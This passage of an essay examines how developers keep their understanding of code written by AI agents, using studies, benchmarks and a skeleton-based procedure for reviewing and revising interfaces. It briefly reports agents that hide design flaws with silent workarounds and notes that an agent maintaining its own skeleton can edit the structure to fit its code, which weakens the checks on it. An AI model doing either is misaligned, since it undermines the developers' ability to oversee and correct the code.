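Afterwards, both groups had to extend their sites without the agent, and did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out: the agent had left its users better code to build on, but they understood it less.

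How the students prompted the agent seems to have affected their comprehension. Nine wrote prompts with code-level details, such as the name of a variable and the page element that should display it. They averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, while the 25 who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%. Both groups had similar backgrounds in web development. However, the groups overlap, the students weren't assigned to them, and nine people is a small sample. The result is still relevant because deciding what to name things and where to put them was the closest these students came to writing an interface by hand.

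Students who reviewed each changed file also scored higher than those who accepted changes automatically (78% against 62%), but they knew more about web development to begin with. They still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how well developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. They gave a random half of 52 developers an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and wasn't significantly faster. The paper gives the difference as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because people without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them.

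Four developers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%. Two who had it generate the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose their own way of working. It also cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised their scores when they later worked without it, mostly among those who had asked for explanations. Getting finished work from AI often reduces understanding, but other ways of using it don't have to.

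*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found that students with ChatGPT earned higher marks for their code than those without it (89% against 69%) but remembered less of it immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). Over the next 48 hours, the two groups forgot at a similar rate. This suggests that the students with ChatGPT took in less at the start, so a later reminder wouldn't have restored what they had missed.

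None of these experiments compares people who wrote the interfaces by hand with people who left them to the agent. The skeleton experiments by Golatkar and colleagues measured only programs. The claim that writing the structure preserves understanding is therefore supported by an argument and some indirect evidence, but no direct test. One wouldn't be hard to design. Two groups could build the same program with an agent, one from skeletons they had written and the other from a prompt. A month later, the researchers would propose a change, ask each developer which functions it would affect, and compare the answers with the functions it actually affected.

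### More code for each reviewer

Developers can also get to know code by reviewing it, but agents have left them less time to do so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. Of the 802 developers in the data, 564 were active for at least three months, and their monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company later reverted stayed flat.

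The flat revert rate is good news, but it is weak evidence that people still understand the code. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. An agent can often make the repair, so people could lose track of the code for a long time before the revert rate changed.

The review data are less reassuring. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so reviewers had about twice as many to handle on average.

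| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved the additional ones without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but it's unlikely that they all did, since the median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

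This happens at other companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines as they did in early 2024. Comments also declined on pull requests with no visible trace of AI, either because reviewers have less time for everything or because some of those pull requests contain unlabelled AI-written code.

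Reviewers also report looking for different things. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and received 2,590 survey responses. Of the 322 respondents who answered questions about how their reviews had changed, 71% said that they now focus more on design and intent, and 14% disagreed. However, 44% said that code authors now discuss the design with them less beforehand, and 20% disagreed. At this company, then, many design discussions now start at review, when the code already exists. A skeleton moves that discussion earlier, when changing a decision means editing a few lines.

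In the same survey, 49% of respondents also said they more often meet authors who can't explain their own changes, while 26% said they meet them less often. Respondents who used AI for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume, though most thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. One interviewee hesitated to automate reviews fully because reading them was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

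Two vendor-sponsored surveys suggest that developers have trouble understanding AI-written code. *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, commissioned by Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of bugs. It found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. Both results are opinions that suit the sponsor, so the experiments are much better evidence of a gap in understanding.

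### What experienced developers read

Some developers still read all of the agent's code. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish the plan he had written. Of the 99 survey respondents, 50 mentioned that they decide the architecture or its requirements.

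Nine of the 13 were working in their own field, and they carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who were working on something unfamiliar, watched what the agent did and checked whether the program worked, but didn't necessarily read the code. That is understandable, because reading unfamiliar code is slow, but it can leave a developer responsible for a part of the system that nobody understands.

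Huang and colleagues recorded what these developers did and said, but did not measure whether their code was better or whether they understood it. They observed each person for only 45 minutes and recruited the survey's respondents from AI projects on GitHub. Agents have also improved a lot since then, and a developer who now receives several large changes a day may no longer be able to read them all.

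In July 2026, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a conference on software patterns, and reported it in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). The group agreed that people should continue to make the architectural decisions, answer for the results and write the rules that agents must follow. One participant's team has a rules document that only people may edit, much like a protected skeleton. People who attend such a conference probably value architecture already, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that architecture needs people.

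Several participants in the group were willing to accept code they didn't fully understand if they could estimate how much damage it might do. One thought people could still take responsibility for a component without knowing how it worked inside, as long as it was contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. The group would decide how closely to check something by its *criticality*, which combines how uncertain it is with how hard it would be to change later.

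### A review order based on the skeleton

A skeleton records where the boundaries are and which functions share obligations, so a reviewer can read the most critical code first. Suppose an agent opens a pull request that changes about fifty functions to let the shop's customers return single items from an order.

Before looking at the agent's change, the developer can write down which modules it should affect, then compare that list with the files that changed. This takes a minute and directly tests how well the developer can predict a change's effects. If the change unexpectedly touches the monthly report, for example, the developer has a dependency to learn about, whether or not the code is correct.

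Three commands then find most of what to read first:

```text
git diff main -- shop/skeleton.py INVARIANTS.md checks/ tests/
git diff main -- shop | grep -E '^[+-] *(async def|def|class|@)'
git diff main -- shop | grep -E '^[+] *(from|import) '
```

The first shows changes to the skeleton, the invariants, the checks and the tests. The second lists functions, classes and decorators that the agent added, removed or changed, though it shows only the first line of a long signature. The third lists new imports.

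The reviewer starts with changes to interfaces, because an error there spreads to every caller and because they don't need to read the code behind an interface they are going to reject. Here the agent has added an optional list of items to `cancel_order`, and the type checker accepts the change. The reviewer has to decide whether returning one item counts as a cancellation or needs its own function. The reviewer also checks for deleted and weakened tests in this step. *Windows on Black Boxes*, an essay on what can replace reading the code, treats a deleted test as a claim that the product has changed. If the reviewer can't name the promise to customers that no longer applies, they should restore the test.

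The reviewer next checks calls across module boundaries. The architecture check has already rejected forbidden imports, so the reviewer can concentrate on permitted calls that rely on a bad assumption. The monthly report's use of the receipt would appear in the diff as something like `refund.receipt[:10]`. No automatic check rejects that line, but a reviewer who knows that receipts belong to the payments module will wonder why a report slices one. The third command doesn't find values that come from another module, so the reviewer should trace those too.

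The reviewer then reads the full bodies of the risky functions. `INVARIANTS.md` names most of them, since it lists the functions that must protect customers' orders, money and private data. A function that changes any of these and isn't in the file should probably be added. For each body, the reviewer asks what happens if it stops halfway, if it runs twice, and if the wrong customer calls it. In this pull request, the reviewer may need to read ten of the fifty functions this way.

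Finally, the reviewer reads a few of the other forty functions, chosen at random. Suppose four of the forty contain a serious fault. A reviewer who reads five has a 43% chance of opening at least one of the four. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people missed a third of the errors in unfamiliar code even though they knew there were some. If this reviewer also misses a third, the chance of finding a fault falls to about 30%. That is too low for cleaning up a single pull request, but over ten similar ones the chance of finding at least one fault is about 97%. The sample therefore shows whether the unread code is generally sound. If it isn't, the developer can read more of it or write more contracts. The choice has to be random because a reviewer who picks functions with familiar names will keep learning about the same part of the program.

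This order follows from how a skeleton divides the work, and nobody appears to have compared it with reading the files from top to bottom. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", where an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. If every pull request changes the skeleton, reviewers will soon do the first step without thinking too. The order works best when interface changes are rare enough that each one merits discussion.

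### When the interface is wrong about what is behind it

Leaving most function bodies unread is safe only as long as each interface correctly describes the code behind it. Suppose the shop changes its payment company, and an agent rewrites the body of `payments.send_back`. According to its contract, the function returns a receipt once the money has left. The new company answers "pending" at first and sometimes refuses the refund an hour later, but the agent's code returns a receipt as soon as it gets any answer. The signatures haven't changed, `refund` raises the order's total, and the customer gets an email about money that never arrives. A developer who reads only interfaces will look for the fault outside `send_back`.

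*Windows on Black Boxes* argues that agents have made this problem worse. Ousterhout's deep modules let a programmer use a module without reading its implementation, but a programmer with doubts could always read it. If an agent rewrites the module between runs, whatever the programmer learns from reading it is soon out of date. The essay instead recommends relying on tests at the boundary and records of what the program does when it runs.

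For `send_back`, a test at the boundary could use an imitation of the payment company:

```python
def test_receipt_means_the_money_has_left():
    payment_company.will_answer("pending")
    with pytest.raises(NotSentYet):
        payments.send_back("payment-17", 2500)
```

The test doesn't depend on how the body works, so it remains valid however often the agent rewrites the body. It also lets us check a sentence in the contract by running code. But somebody has to think of testing a pending payment. Tests of one module can also miss its effects on others. According to the essay, Kent Beck, who popularised writing tests before code, carefully tested his first feature at Facebook and still caused an incident through connected code he hadn't found.

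Records from the running program can reveal faults that nobody thought of. Every night, the shop could compare its own refunds with the payment company's statement. A mismatch would show that something is wrong, whatever the cause, though some customers would already have waited a day. The record has to come from outside the suspect code. The essay's author discovered this when he had an automated review examine 83 files he had changed in a day, first for style and requirements and then for what the program reports when it runs. The first pass found nine problems, including repeated code. The second found that the program logged a message as sent even when the messaging service Telegram had rejected it, so anyone relying on that log would have thought the message had gone out.

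Developers can also still read the code more often than the objection implies. The author admits that his own code doesn't change that fast on most days, and a developer can slow the changes further where it matters. If the developer puts the body of `send_back`, which may be thirty lines long, in its own file and requires approval for every edit, as with the skeleton, it might change twice a year and be well worth knowing. The agent can still rewrite the receipt-formatting code every afternoon. If a risky body is too long for anyone to read, the developer should have the agent split it before merging.

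## Changing the skeleton when requirements change or the design was wrong

Tests and reviews compare the agent's code with the skeleton, but sometimes the mistake is in the skeleton. Programmers often discover a good structure only while writing the code. A developer who writes all the types and signatures first therefore makes the most lasting decisions before they know much about the program.

In *Conversation*, an exchange on Martin Fowler's website, Joshi and Fowler (2025) argue from long experience as programmers that the first specification is at best a hypothesis. Joshi calls this "Upfront Specification Impossibility". Programmers make small decisions as they write code, such as whether something should be a separate class, and learn the structure of the solution by trying them out. When Fowler finds some behaviour hard to express with the abstractions he has created, he takes that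 as a sign to refine them. Joshi adds that reviewing finished code is less effective, because the code already contains the decisions.

Skeletons are especially open to this objection because the developer doesn't write the bodies. If the types make `refund` awkward to write, the agent has to deal with that, and the developer may never find out.

Joshi and Fowler object to fixing the skeleton too early, but they don't conclude that the agent should choose the structure. They want the developer to stay in control while discovering the abstractions, and to use a model at that stage mainly to see alternatives quickly, for example by having it rewrite a piece of code in another language. Once the abstractions are stable, the model can do the repetitive work. A developer can meet part of their objection by writing the two or three most awkward functions by hand before the remaining stubs, or by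 having the agent build a version to throw away. Hashimoto found the fault in his view model only by reading code that he then discarded.

The developer can change the skeleton later. Agents make this less work because they can rewrite all the affected bodies, but they also make it harder to notice that the skeleton needs changing.

### Signs that the skeleton is wrong

A programmer who has to write the same clumsy conversion for the fifth time will probably complain to whoever designed the interface, but an agent will usually just write it. In *On the Role and Design of Software Interfaces in the LLM context*, Dominic Orchard (2026) fears that heavy use of language models will reinforce bad interfaces, because the model "papers over the cracks" and repeatedly puts extra effort into finding a way to reach its goal. He expects the resulting code to be wasteful to generate and possibly bloated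 and hard to maintain. He did not measure this, but some of the agents in Canedo's experiment did invent workarounds when the comment service had no way to determine whom to notify.

Code with such workarounds can pass every test, so the developer has to look for them. Four signs are worth checking:

- **Parameter lists grow.** `refund(order, amount)` becomes `refund(order, amount, reason="", notify=True, fee=0)`. The type checker won't object to optional parameters, but the function may be doing several jobs, or a type may be missing.
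- **Several bodies contain the same conversion.** The shop's `Customer` stores the address as a single string. If the shipping, tax and invoice modules each split it into street, city and country, the address should be a type of its own.
- **Bodies get data from places that weren't meant to supply it.** The monthly report that reads dates from receipts does this because nothing in the skeleton stores the date of a refund.
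- **One small change touches many modules.** If a new reason for cancelling an order means editing seven files, the skeleton has probably spread one decision across all seven.

Each sign can appear even when the design is sound. Adding a second currency to a shop means changing many modules under almost any design, and a workaround in a script that runs once does no harm. A sign that recurs in unrelated tasks is stronger evidence of a design problem. The developer can have the agent search for these signs, for example by asking it every month to list new optional parameters, repeated conversions and commits that touched more than three modules.

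### A procedure for revising it

Suppose customers want the order page to show when the shop sent each refund. An agent whose instructions say to stop if it can't write a body without changing a type won't stop here, because it can copy the trick with the receipts. The instructions have to describe the workaround as well:

```text
Stop before writing a body that needs data no type or signature
provides, a new parameter, or a conversion that another body has.
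Report what is missing, the smallest interface change that would
supply it, the functions it affects, and the workaround you would
otherwise have used.
```

The agent then edits nothing and reports:

```text
Missing:     the date of each refund
Proposal:    add the date of the latest refund to Order
Affects:     refund, orders.load, orders.save
Workaround:  read the date from the receipt, as monthly_report does
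```

The last line tells the developer about a dependency that they may not have known about. The proposal itself is too small. The developer knows that customers often return items one at a time, so an order can have several refunds, and decides to store a list. Fields that stay the same are left out here:

```python
# Before
@dataclass
class Refund:
    ...
    receipt: str

@dataclass
class Order:
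    ...
    refunded: int            # cents

# After
@dataclass
class Refund:
    ...
    receipt: str
    sent_on: date

@dataclass
class Order:
    ...
    refunds: list[Refund]

    @property
    def refunded(self) -> int:
        return sum(r.amount for r in self.refunds)
```

The developer puts this change in its own commit with the new contract for `refund`, which now requires it to add a dated entry to `order.refunds`. A reviewer can then read the whole design decision in about ten lines, without two hundred lines of new bodies around it. The program doesn't work yet, so the commit should stay on a branch until the new bodies are ready.

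The type checker now finds most of the affected code. It reports `refund`, which tries to increase a total that is now read-only and creates a `Refund` without a date, and `orders.load`, which still passes in the old total. `cancel_order` needs no change, because existing code can still read `order.refunded`. The type checker misses the monthly report function, because taking the first ten characters of a string is still valid, so the developer has to add that function to the list from the agent's report.

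For each affected function, the developer can have the agent patch the old body or put the stub back and write a new one. Golatkar and colleagues favour clean rewrites, arguing that a lasting skeleton records which decisions are requirements, so the agent doesn't have to keep adding patches to preserve accidental behaviour. They didn't test this separately, and it holds only if the skeleton does record the requirements. For example, the old `refund` raises an error when the amount is too large. If neither the contract nor a test mentions that, the new body might refund whatever is left instead. Before deleting a body, the developer should ask the agent for a list of everything the body does that no contract or test requires, and decide what to keep.

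Mistakes in stored types are harder to fix than mistakes in signatures, because the agent can rewrite the code but can't regenerate the shop's data. The database has only one refund total for each old order. The payment company's statements list every refund with its date and amount, so a one-off script can rebuild the missing entries and check that they add up to the old total for each order. Without those statements, the dates would be lost.

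### What happens to code over many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents have to keep building on code they structured themselves. The skeleton experiments took 35 programs from this benchmark, but in this study the agents built each program in three to eight steps. At each step, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications described only what the program should do, and the agents could not see the tests.

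One of the 36 problems is to build a tool that searches source code. The first step covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite a lot of code at the second step and again at the fifth.

None of the 15 models completed a problem without failing a test at some step. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 steps, or 28.1% if tests carried over from earlier steps are excluded. Code erosion, the share of complexity in highly complex functions, rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical branches for each of seven options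 and never moved them into a helper.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The two groups aren't closely matched, since each agent was adding whole features to a small new program, while many of the projects were large and mature. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested.

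Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code much more than it slowed the later decline in quality. When GPT-5.5 was given a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it fully passed only 9.2% of the steps. Across the models that received such instructions, quality still mostly declined from step to step. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it had the list of bad habits.

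The benchmark had no condition with a hand-written skeleton, so it doesn't show that one would have stopped the decline. A developer who wrote a skeleton for the first step of the search tool might well have designed it for Python alone, just as the agents could. But the developer could revise it at the second step, when the need for a type representing a language becomes clear, which takes less work than waiting until the fifth step.

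A stable structure doesn't protect behaviour that already works, as Sagenschneider's experiment with sixty business rules shows. In the last twelve changes, the agent got the new rule right at least 98% of the time in every condition, but all the rules so far still worked in only 3% to 33% of versions. With plain requests, the share was 27% for Spring and 33% for OfficeFloor, the framework that fixes where new code goes. That difference is too small to mean much with ten runs each. Adding an agent to review each change for structure didn't help, and the shares were lower, at 3% and 13%.

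Those figures look worse than the agent's work was, because one broken rule that nobody repairs makes every later version fail. If each change had a 2% chance of permanently breaking an earlier rule, the chance of no broken rules after sixty changes would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The agent also never saw the tests, whereas a developer can have it run the whole suite after each change. When the shop revises its skeleton, it should therefore run the old tests for every feature that uses the changed types, including features whose bodies the agent didn't touch.

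Evidence from real projects is more reassuring about the boundaries between components than about the code inside them. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Java projects that had adopted agents grew 12.8% more in code size over six months than similar projects, but their number of architectural smells rose by only 1.1%, which could easily be chance. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the drop only reflects the added lines.

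Besides circular dependencies, the analysis covered oversized components, components that too many others depend on, and packages that rely on less stable ones. It can't detect whether the code follows its developers' intended design, so it would miss the monthly report's use of receipts. It also failed on some projects, often the largest, and in the worst case their absence could hide the true effect.

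The results are worse for code inside functions. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design and found that, after projects adopted agents, warnings from code-analysis tools rose by about 18% and *cognitive complexity*, a measure of how hard the control flow is to follow, rose by about 39%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but haven't tested, the explanation that agents write more complex code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. If so, a developer with a sound skeleton should expect function bodies to need rewriting more often than boundaries need changing, at least in an established project.

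Written guidance for agents may slow the growth of code complexity. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), cognitive complexity rose by 26.7% after teams adopted agents in repositories with configuration files for AI tools, compared with 52.7% in repositories without such files. But teams that write these files may also be more careful or use better models.

### Who should maintain the skeleton

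If the agent could keep the skeleton up to date by itself, the developer would save a lot of work. In another experiment by Golatkar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 20 programs from ProgramBench twice, once with only the code and once while also maintaining a skeleton. After each round, the researchers revealed more failing tests and started a new conversation, carrying over the code and any skeleton. By the eighth round, both versions had similar error rates, but the agent with the skeleton had run the original program 32% fewer times. It also cost less, and its code was less eroded.

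A skeleton apparently helps an agent by serving as notes that last from one session to the next, even if no person writes or approves it. The experiment used only one model. The program the agent was copying never changed, so the experiment tested repairs to an incomplete program, not responses to new requirements.

If an agent maintains the skeleton on its own, it takes over the developer's decisions about structure. Checks on that structure also become much weaker, because the agent can edit the skeleton when the code doesn't match it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an industrial study in which human architects did the same, often changing their model of the architecture instead of the code that violated it. Approval rules for interface files prevent silent edits, but they don't help if the developer approves whatever the agent proposes.

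Agents can also change a structure that ordinary instructions leave unchanged. The reviewing agent in Sagenschneider's OfficeFloor version did this by suggesting merges of existing functions, which the first agent could then rewire. The most complex file's share of the program's total complexity rose from 8.6% to 13.5%. No person decided on this change, though it may have been an improvement, since the Spring code, where complexity was more concentrated, was easier to understand.

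Foresight is the hardest loss to see. In the refund example, the developer had to think about how customers return items, which functions use the total, and what to do about old orders. Someone who only clicks "approve" on the agent's first proposal gets a date on the order page but learns none of this, and the design fails as soon as a customer receives a second refund.

A reasonable division is for the developer to write changes to the shared types, the list of modules and the invariants, because these are few and affect the most code. The agent can draft the remaining signatures and update lists, such as the functions that take part in an invariant, for the developer to review. On a team, whoever is responsible for a module's data should decide on changes to its interface after consulting the people whose code calls it.

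### Adding a skeleton to existing code

Most programs don't start with a skeleton. A developer can easily extract one with a tool such as `stubgen`, which comes with the Python type checker mypy and lists the signatures of existing functions. But the extracted skeleton doesn't distinguish deliberate design choices from accidents of the old code. If the developer protects it unchanged, the agent will preserve the accidents too.

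It is better to start with one module, preferably one that owns important data and changes often, such as `orders` in the shop. The developer extracts its signatures, removes those that nothing outside the module should call, and writes contracts for the rest. Tests of the module's current behavior come next, before the agent rewrites anything. The developer can then protect that interface and move on to another module when that module needs to change.

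Rules about imports need more care, because old code often breaks them already. Such violations also tend to last. Of the 51 rules that the checker in the *Map* study reported as broken from the start, 50 were still broken at the end. The study recommends stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the shop, that could be:

```text
Target:      only shop/orders.py imports shop.database
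Exceptions:  features/export.py, features/stock.py (older code)
Direction:   add no exceptions; remove one when you rewrite its file
```

One project in the study told agents not to import a library of interface components because the team was "actively removing" it. Forbidden imports fell from 132 to 74. This doesn't prove that the wording helped, since the team was already removing the library.

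The prose in a skeleton also goes out of date, and people tend to correct it immediately or not at all. In one study, developers or their agents had fixed or removed 61% of the 1,151 references to files and folders that became wrong when the code changed, mostly in the same commit as the code. The other 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. So when the shop adds the new types, it should use the same pull request to update any invariant that mentions `refunded`, because the type checker won't report an outdated sentence.
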